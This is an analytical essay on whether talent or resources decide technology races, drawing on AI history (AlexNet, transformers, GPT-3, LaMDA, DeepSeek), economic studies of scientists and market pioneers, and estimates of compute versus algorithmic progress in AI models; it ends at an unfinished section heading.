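A team from Google and Stanford had far more equipment than the Toronto researchers. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million still images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Although nobody labeled the images, some of the network's units came to respond to particular things such as faces or cats. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always guessing that there was no face.

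The Toronto team was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs in five or six days. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

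Le and colleagues also tested their network on ImageNet photographs. It labeled 15.8% correctly, but that score is not comparable to AlexNet's because the network had one guess among 22,000 categories. AlexNet had much more influence on image recognition in the following years and cost a tiny fraction as much.

Krizhevsky wrote unusually fast code for the Toronto team's graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, as training mostly requires. The team also depended on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that it got for free. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid thousands of online workers to label the photographs and then gave the collection away, as the public genome project did with its sequence. But every contestant had the same photographs, so they don't explain why this team won.

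Better engineering soon cut the price of Google's experiment too. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, in a couple of days on three machines containing 12 graphics chips. Its best unit for faces scored 88% on a nearly identical test. The Register (2013) put the cost of the new equipment at about $20,000, compared with $1 million for Google's. Andrew Ng was an author of both papers, so this was not a case of outsiders beating a rich company.

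Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network six times larger, with 11 billion weights, and it did slightly worse. Its best unit for detecting cats scored 69.4%, down from 73.0% in the smaller network. Their method did not benefit from the extra size.

### Google buys the winners

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products and auctioned it in December 2012. Google won with a $44 million bid. In early 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported $650 million. Google could easily afford both, and for a while it employed a large share of the world's best deep learning researchers.

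Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Elon Musk and other founders set it up partly in response to Google's growing stature in AI.

Google's remaining researchers produced the design behind nearly all later language models. It began at a lunch in 2017, when three of them were discussing how to improve translation, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023). Earlier networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, which was slow and wasted the power of chips that can do many calculations at once. The new design, the transformer, processes all the words together and estimates how much each one matters to the meaning of the others. It could correctly link "it" to the animal in "the animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", and to the street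 when the last word is changed to "wide".

Some colleagues thought the idea for the transformer sounded mad, but a team of eight had it working within five months. Training their largest translation model took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, so even in 2017 a decisive experiment could be cheap. Google published the design, so any competitor could use it.

### Two readings of the Bitter Lesson

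Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers like to build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that can use much more computation overtakes theirs. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

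The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere, since people still design the network, choose how to train it and label the data. Networks like AlexNet can recognize an object anywhere in a picture because their designers built that ability in. Learning it from examples would take far more computation. Brooks wants to compare everything each approach uses, including human effort and electricity, and he objects that many of the new networks are too expensive for any but very large companies to train.

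Sutton's essay can support two forecasts. If it means that computing power beats clever design, a forecaster should bet on whoever has the most chips. If it means that the skill lies in finding methods that can use more computation, the best researchers still matter a great deal, because many methods stop improving as they grow, as the 11-billion-weight network did. The second reading fits the text better, because Sutton compares methods over decades in which computation became cheaper for everyone, not rich and poor laboratories in the same year. It also brings him closer to Brooks, since both leave people to design the learning method.

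### GPT-3 and Microsoft's money

Google had more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI built the first model like GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, which took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model in the transformer paper had needed less than a ten-thousandth of that. GPT-3 could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, mostly could not. OpenAI changed little in the design between the two models, so scale accounts for most of the difference.

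Google had more computing power than OpenAI, and its own staff had invented the transformer, but OpenAI's researchers bet earlier and more heavily on enlarging a simple model that predicts text. They had evidence that this would work, because Kaplan, who was then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues had found that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and training compute grow.

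OpenAI could not have funded this plan with donations for long. It began as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion but received only about $130 million. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics chips. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and later obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3. Lambda, a cloud computing company, estimated that the GPT-3 training run would cost about $4.6 million, so OpenAI needed most of the money for experiments, salaries and larger, later models.

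Microsoft needed OpenAI as well. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in an email that the company was years behind its competitors in training large models. Microsoft had a famous research division and more cash than almost any other company, yet it paid a small outside team. The second reading of Sutton's lesson explains why OpenAI's judgment was valuable, but the team still needed a sponsor to act on it, so talent and resources were complements here.

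### Why Google was not first with a popular chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became the first chatbot with a mass audience. Google had been developing something similar for years. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the transformer paper, then joined the project, and the team gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 and, as Fortune (2023) reports, let a few invited novelists try a writing tool based on it.

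A shortage of computing power or researchers does not explain the delay well. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model that had taken about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, eight times as much as GPT-3. By one estimate, 7,133 Google employees worked on AI in early 2023, when OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers.

However, Google was slow to concentrate these resources on language models. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, co-founder Brin (2025) admits that the company "messed up" by investing too little after publishing the transformer. Former employees told Bloomberg that ideas had to pass through several layers of management and that Google Brain, the division where many of them worked, had no clear direction. Illia Polosukhin, another of the transformer's authors, said that Google would not pursue an idea unless it could become a billion-dollar business. Former employees may judge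 Google harshly, but Brin has less reason to do so.

Lack of focus helps explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 first. By 2021, though, Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, and its executives decided not to release it. They had already refused even a limited release of an earlier chatbot, Meena, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot in 2016 after users got it to post messages supporting Hitler, and Google had a search business to protect. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and later ran Microsoft's AI division, recalls in ITPro that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who expected LaMDA to be unsafe, invent facts and undermine search.

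Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says the company held LaMDA back because it was not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Google's later behavior suggests that this was only part of the reason, since it opened its chatbot Bard to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, even though Bard still made factual errors. Like the incumbent in Reinganum's model, Google had profits to protect and was slow to replace its old product. Once a competitor threatened those profits, Google accepted risks it had refused the year before. OpenAI had also been cautious, initially holding back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but it had no comparable business to lose.

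All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, the last of them in 2023, but their departures were not the main cause of the delay. Shazeer and De Freitas left in late 2021, after LaMDA was working, because they could not release it. Pichai had asked them to stay but had not promised a public launch. Their new company, Character, opened its chatbot to the public about two months before ChatGPT but never attracted as large an audience. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and rehire both men, about 60 times what it had paid for the AlexNet team.

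### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the following calculation:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Pretraining took more than 95% of the hours and ran on 2,048 chips for less than two months. The report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and trial experiments. The calculation also omits salaries, and renting the chips for two months costs much less than owning them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

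The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. DeepSeek saved computation by dividing the model into many "experts", so that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each fragment of text. Its engineers also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. They scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data, which largely made up for the H800's slow connections.

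Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison for V3 than GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than two years earlier. Many people compared V3 with GPT-4, whose training *LLMs4All* (2025) puts at $50 million to $100 million, but DeepSeek considered V3 comparable to Sonnet. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that cost $25 million to train would cost about $9 million to match seven months later and about $5.6 million ten months later. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but on these numbers DeepSeek was roughly keeping up with the industry's normal rate of improvement.

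The excitement came from both V3 and a later model, R1. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with reinforcement learning and which performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tests. Anyone could download R1 for free. DeepSeek's app became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

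R1 showed that a skilled follower with inferior chips could close a gap of a few months. DeepSeek did not need famous or well-traveled scientists to do it. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) notes that all its researchers were from China and that many had never studied or worked at a university abroad. The episode is much weaker evidence that a poorly funded team could do the same. DeepSeek had a wealthy owner and thousands of chips, and it knew from o1 that the approach could work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips.

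### An earlier race for computers

American export controls also affected a race to forecast the weather by computer. In 1950 a team that included the mathematician John von Neumann used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to produce the first forecasts of this kind. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Several countries then tried to turn the method into a regular service, and Yang gives these dates:

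| Country | First computer for weather forecasting | First regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |

Four of the five countries started in the same year they got a computer, which suggests that access to a machine was usually the bottleneck. Yet Sweden beat the much richer United States. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, one of the world's leading meteorologists, had moved back to Stockholm from America and invited his former colleagues to join him. When American officials signaled that they would restrict computer exports, Sweden built its own machine, which was briefly the fastest in the world. Sweden's weather office doubted that the method was ready, so Rossby persuaded the air force to pay for it.

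Britain had excellent meteorologists and wartime experience with computers, but by Yang's figures its first weather computer was only a fortieth as fast as Japan's. The head of its research program also preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere, which needed more computation, and was unenthusiastic about replacing human forecasters. In 1965 the British office got a faster computer and a new director, either of which might have been enough to start regular forecasts. The director announced them within a month of taking the job, although his staff had asked for another six to twelve months.

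Japan's researchers began publishing on the subject in 1950, when many of the graduate students among them had to work as tutors to support themselves. For most of the decade they had only a slow machine built from electrical relays. Almost a dozen of these students moved to American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s because Japan lacked money.

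## Statistical studies of scientists and companies

Japan's weather researchers lacked both money and the colleagues who had left for America, so it is hard to say which shortage held them back more. German and Austrian universities provide the closest thing to a direct test of which loss does more harm, because they lost scientists and buildings in separate events that had little to do with the quality of their research.

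### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in 1933, and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. Some departments lost many of their leading researchers, while others lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare how output changed in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments with heavy and light losses.

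Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05, a quarter as much. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle of the ranking to ahead of only 42% of the others, while the loss of buildings would leave it ahead of 48%.

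Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980. Dismissing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists.

The long-run result partly reflects which losses departments could replace, since governments paid to rebuild after the war but most of the dismissed scientists never returned. The study also does not show whether a university should spend extra money on salaries or laboratories, because 10% of a department's scientists and 10% of its buildings may not cost the same.

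Science in the 1930s was also cheap. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 with apparatus that fits on one table, and mathematicians needed even less. A chemist whose building burned down could work in a borrowed room, but a particle physicist today who lost the use of an accelerator would struggle to find another. In such fields, losing equipment could do much more harm than it did in Waldinger's data.

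Newer evidence suggests that some equipment is very hard to replace. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialized equipment and materials they had created over time for a particular line of research suffered a large and lasting fall in output. One weakness is that bad management may have caused some accidents, in which case the laboratory's output might have fallen anyway.

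Specialized equipment is hard to classify as either talent or resources, because it reflects years of a scientist's decisions and a rich rival cannot buy it ready-made.

### When a star scientist dies

Scientists who work with a star may do well because the star helps them, or because stars choose able partners. A star's sudden death helps separate the two explanations, since it ends the help but leaves the partners as able as before. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. The study followed 5,267 of their co-authors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star co-authors had not died.

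The co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, with each paper weighted by how often scientists cite the journal that published it. The decline was about 5% when papers they wrote with the star are excluded. It took three or four years to become clear, and the co-authors' output did not recover.

Stars also control money and favors, so Azoulay and colleagues checked whether losing access to these explained the co-authors' decline. The decline was no steeper if the star had sat on the committees that review federal grant applications, and not significantly steeper if the star had unusually large grants. It was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's. It also seemed steeper if other scientists had cited the star heavily, though that difference could be due to chance. The co-authors had apparently lost a source of ideas more than a source of funds,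 although the researchers could not rule out the loss of other help, such as the star's influence with journal editors.

A drop of 8% is large for such loose connections. On average, a co-author had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the star died. The estimate also excludes the star's own work and the effect on students in the star's laboratory, so a research group that loses its star probably suffers a much larger drop. The study's main weakness is that it covers only the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn that collaboration may work differently in fields that depend more on equipment.

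*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. After a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but other scientists published markedly more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders hesitate to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. A star can therefore strengthen one group while discouraging its competitors. In a race, losing a star may do more to change who is ahead than to slow the field's progress.

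### Where biotechnology companies began

In 1998, Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer published a study of where and when American biotechnology companies began between 1976 and 1989. Newswise reports that they identified 327 star scientists by their outstanding productivity through 1990. They divided the country into 183 regions and tested which regional features predicted the founding of new companies.

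The number of star scientists publishing in a region was one of the best predictors of how many new biotechnology companies it had, even after accounting for leading universities. The number of venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, was a weaker predictor, and regions with more of these firms had fewer new biotechnology companies once the calculation included stars and universities.

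Money may still have mattered, because the number of local investors is a poor measure of how much a company could raise. An investor in New York can back a company in San Diego, but a professor who wants to keep a university laboratory has to start a company near it. Reverse causation is also possible. The study chose its stars by their productivity up to 1990, so some of them may have become stars partly because a company had paid for their research.

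### How pioneers fare against later entrants

Market histories cover a much longer period after an invention. Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books to study 50 kinds of product, and they included the failed pioneers that earlier samples had left out. They preferred accounts written while each market was forming. For 36 of the products, mostly consumer goods, they could compare the pioneer (the first firm to sell the product) with the early leader (the firm that sold the most once the market began to grow).

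| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No longer sold the product under their original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years. Ampex sold the first video recorder in 1963, but RCA and Matsushita, which entered in 1977, came to lead the market. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of consumables such as food and soap. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durable goods.

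Their data also include the firm that first built a working version of each product. That firm still led the market in only three of the 36 cases: vegetable shortening, cola and the telephone (for which Bell shares the credit with two other inventors).

Golder and Tellis think the early leaders succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it. This explanation involves both judgment and money, and the study measured neither. The comparison is also unfair to pioneers, because they include every first entrant, however weak, while early leaders are by definition firms that had already outsold their competitors. Early leaders would probably have outperformed pioneers in later years even if money had no effect.

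The pioneers' own record is firmer evidence. In markets that began after the war, half of them lost the lead within about five years. Golder and Tellis chose some products because they had famous pioneers, which should have made pioneers look more successful than they usually are. The study measured only market share, so many pioneers may still have made good profits before they lost the market.

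### Disk drives and the firms that employees start

Makers of computer disk drives competed to store more data in the same space, so economists can tell which firm was technically ahead at any time. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, as Reinganum's theory predicts. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and at times when many firms were entering the industry. Lerner expected rivalry between particular firms to matter less in those conditions, so this result supports the view that rivalry caused the pattern.

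Timing could partly explain why followers caught up in Lerner's study. A firm is most likely to be in the lead just after it launches its best drive, and it is unlikely to launch a better one immediately. Lerner made some allowance for differences in firms' access to finance, but the result does not show whether followers caught up because they had better engineers. It also comes from a single industry. Large manufacturers in that industry did well in the technology race but became weaker competitors over time, perhaps because their size protected them from the pressure to improve.

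Whether small firms can win may depend on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models a race over several generations of a product, in which employees can leave to start competing firms. In the model, small firms bring their own inventions to market when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one. Once a generation matures, they license their inventions to other firms instead, and the leaders tend to stay ahead. Data on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 support these predictions. A forecaster applying them to another industry would first have to decide which changes count as a new generation, and that is often clear only in hindsight.

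The economist Steven Klepper traced the origins of hundreds of American carmakers and found that companies started by former employees of leading carmakers tended to survive longer than other new firms. Several founders of Hudson, one of the more successful of these companies, had worked at Oldsmobile. They may have learned valuable skills there, but leading firms also hire able people, and their former employees probably find it easier to attract investors. Klepper's evidence therefore does not show how much of the advantage came from talent. Founders also do not need to come from a leading firm, since the founders of Fairchild left a laboratory that never succeeded commercially.

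### Why the findings about scientists and companies differ

The evidence from studies of scientists mostly favors talent, while Golder and Tellis give more credit to resources. The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Waldinger, like Azoulay and his colleagues, counted publications, which require no complementary assets. Golder and Tellis measured market share, often decades after the first sale, when a firm needed many such assets. A brilliant team that lost its market to a large manufacturer would raise the publication count in the first kind of study but appear as a failed pioneer in the second.

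The disk-drive studies support this explanation. They are about companies, but they measure innovation as well as sales. Followers and small firms in these studies do much better than Golder and Tellis's pioneers.

Genentech, an early biotechnology company, shows how a study's conclusion can depend on the stage it examines. Herbert Boyer, a leading scientist in the field, founded the company in 1976 with Robert Swanson, who had worked in venture capital. By 1978, its scientists and their collaborators had made human insulin in bacteria. Eli Lilly, an established drug company, then manufactured and sold the insulin. Researchers studying where companies began would credit Boyer's talent, but those studying insulin sales would credit Lilly's factories and sales force.

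How the studies define winning can't explain the whole difference in their results, because the market studies did not measure engineers' skill. If Matsushita entered the video recorder market with both more money and better engineers than Ampex, Golder and Tellis's data would not show which mattered more.

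## Measurements of what makes AI models better

Golder and Tellis could not tell whether the companies that overtook pioneers had better engineers or only more money. Researchers who study AI models can get closer to an answer by estimating how much compute was used to train each model and comparing models that used the same amount. Any difference in how well those models perform must come from something other than training compute, though not necessarily from talent.

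### How much of a test score comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted them so that random guessing earns zero. Their equation splits each model's result into parts:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model

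The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 when the score is 50%. This scale suits test scores because a model that already gets most questions right has little room to improve. The period term captures improvements in methods across the whole industry, and the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage over small developers. The model term captures whatever remains.

If one developer is 8 times as efficient as another, it gets the same result from an eighth of the compute. Its advantage is 0.789 times the base-10 logarithm of 8 (about 0.90), or 0.71. A model that would otherwise have scored 50% now has odds of e^0.71, or about 2 to 1, of answering correctly, so it scores about 67%. Using 8 times as much compute would have had the same effect. A model that started at 80% would gain less, reaching about 89%.

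At the frontier, growth in compute was far larger than any difference in efficiency. The best model in the first part of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues put the growth in training compute between them at roughly 5,000-fold and divided the improvement as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
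|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the industry | +0.7 |
| Developer's own efficiency | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this estimate, extra compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and they think a company is unlikely to stay ahead unless it has better access to compute than its rivals. Compute matters less away from the frontier. Among all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the variation in performance, while 47% is specific to the individual model.

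The frontier result depends on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, because OpenAI keeps the figure secret. The −1.3 in the table suggests that GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute, but an overestimate would produce the same result. If the true compute were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, and compute still came out as the main cause of progress at the frontier.

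The 0.789 figure is also uncertain. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.467 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 improvement in log-odds. Compute would still be the largest cause, but about a third of the improvement would have come from something else.

### Which developers use compute efficiently

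The same equation gives each developer's efficiency as a multiple of what small developers achieve:

efficiency = 10^(developer term ÷ 0.789)

| Developer | Estimated efficiency (small developers = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 60 |
| 01.AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |

This table is a poor guide to which AI company was leading. Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest, though neither had built the most capable model of its day. DeepSeek ranks last, though engineers admired its V3 model for its efficiency. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that the data can't rule out that they were no better than small developers.

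Some of the apparent efficiency comes from using larger, existing models. Among the major developers' models that scored at least 15%, Nvidia's Minitron 4B used the least training compute. Nvidia made it by trimming a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The formula for training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the advantage of already owning that model looks like research skill.

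Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developers, adjusting for release date, and found that those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold. Many of the same people presumably worked on a company's more and less efficient models, so the average skill of its staff cannot explain this gap. Companies tune some models for particular subjects, and some training runs turn out better than others.

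### Why Anthropic credits algorithms instead

Kaplan, by contrast, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The estimate for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025, is 40 times 10^26 FLOP. If both figures are right, only better methods could explain the difference.

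*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports that McCandlish supports regulating models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had earlier backed. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the disclosure was not purely self-serving.

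Reinforcement learning explains part of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on the compute these models use when reasoning. Yet much of the progress since 2024 came from training such models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) recounts that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's losses also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

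Independent measurements fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest cause. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and a reasoning model uses more of it for every answer, so some of the gain attributed to better methods came from using more compute.

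Pretraining progress has since sped up as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs or better methods could explain the faster fall, so it doesn't settle which matters more. It does show that data ending in March 2025 are a poor guide to what drives progress now.

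The choice of test seems to matter less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. However, both tests consist of self-contained questions, so neither measures whether a model can finish a long programming job, the kind of work developers now use reinforcement learning to teach.

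The way companies measure improvements in algorithms could also overstate them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably measure them. Suppose the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that its methods are 3.3 times as efficient. But at 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient, so part of the reported gain depends on the company having bought more chips.

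### One training run and everything behind it

The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if we separate the cost of a single training run from a company's total spending on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's spending in those three months.

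Anthropic spent some of the remaining money running its models for customers, but it also had to find the methods that made its training runs so cheap. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Mertens and colleagues include only the compute used to train the finished model in their equation, so an improvement that took a thousand experiments to discover counts as efficiency. A company can therefore look frugal by Kaplan's measure while spending far more on chips than almost anyone else.

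This seems to me too strong a conflict to blame on bad data alone.

More likely, both accounts are partly right. Compute improved the most capable models until early 2025, and companies with a lot of it then found ways to get more from each training run.

### How quickly methods improve

Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year rests on a simple equation. Its researchers combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability, placed 179 models on it, and assumed that

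capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here, k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

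yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k greatly changes the estimated yearly gain because k is part of the exponent. The first Llama family alone implies a fivefold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that methods did not improve.

The answer also depends on which models researchers track. When Epoch AI tracked the models with the best methods instead of the highest capability, its estimate of the yearly gain rose to about ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimated a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold. A commenter on the essay objected that this result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge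 amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

If the objection is right, those two models are good examples of money replacing skill. Meta and xAI got close to the frontier by spending heavily, but competitors with better methods could soon reach the same level for less money.

### Improvements that only work at scale

An earlier study credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in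 small models.

Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The advantage rose to 29 times when they required a lower error, and they calculate that it was about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017.

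The other change corrected a mistake about how to use extra compute. In 2020, Kaplan and several colleagues advised developers to put most of it into larger models and relatively little into more training data. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models.

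Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They had to extrapolate a long way because their own models had fewer than 30 million weights. But if they are right, a published method does not help all developers equally. One that saves a university group 10% of its compute might save a rich company 75%, which would increase the company's lead even though both have access to the method.

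### Better data or better models

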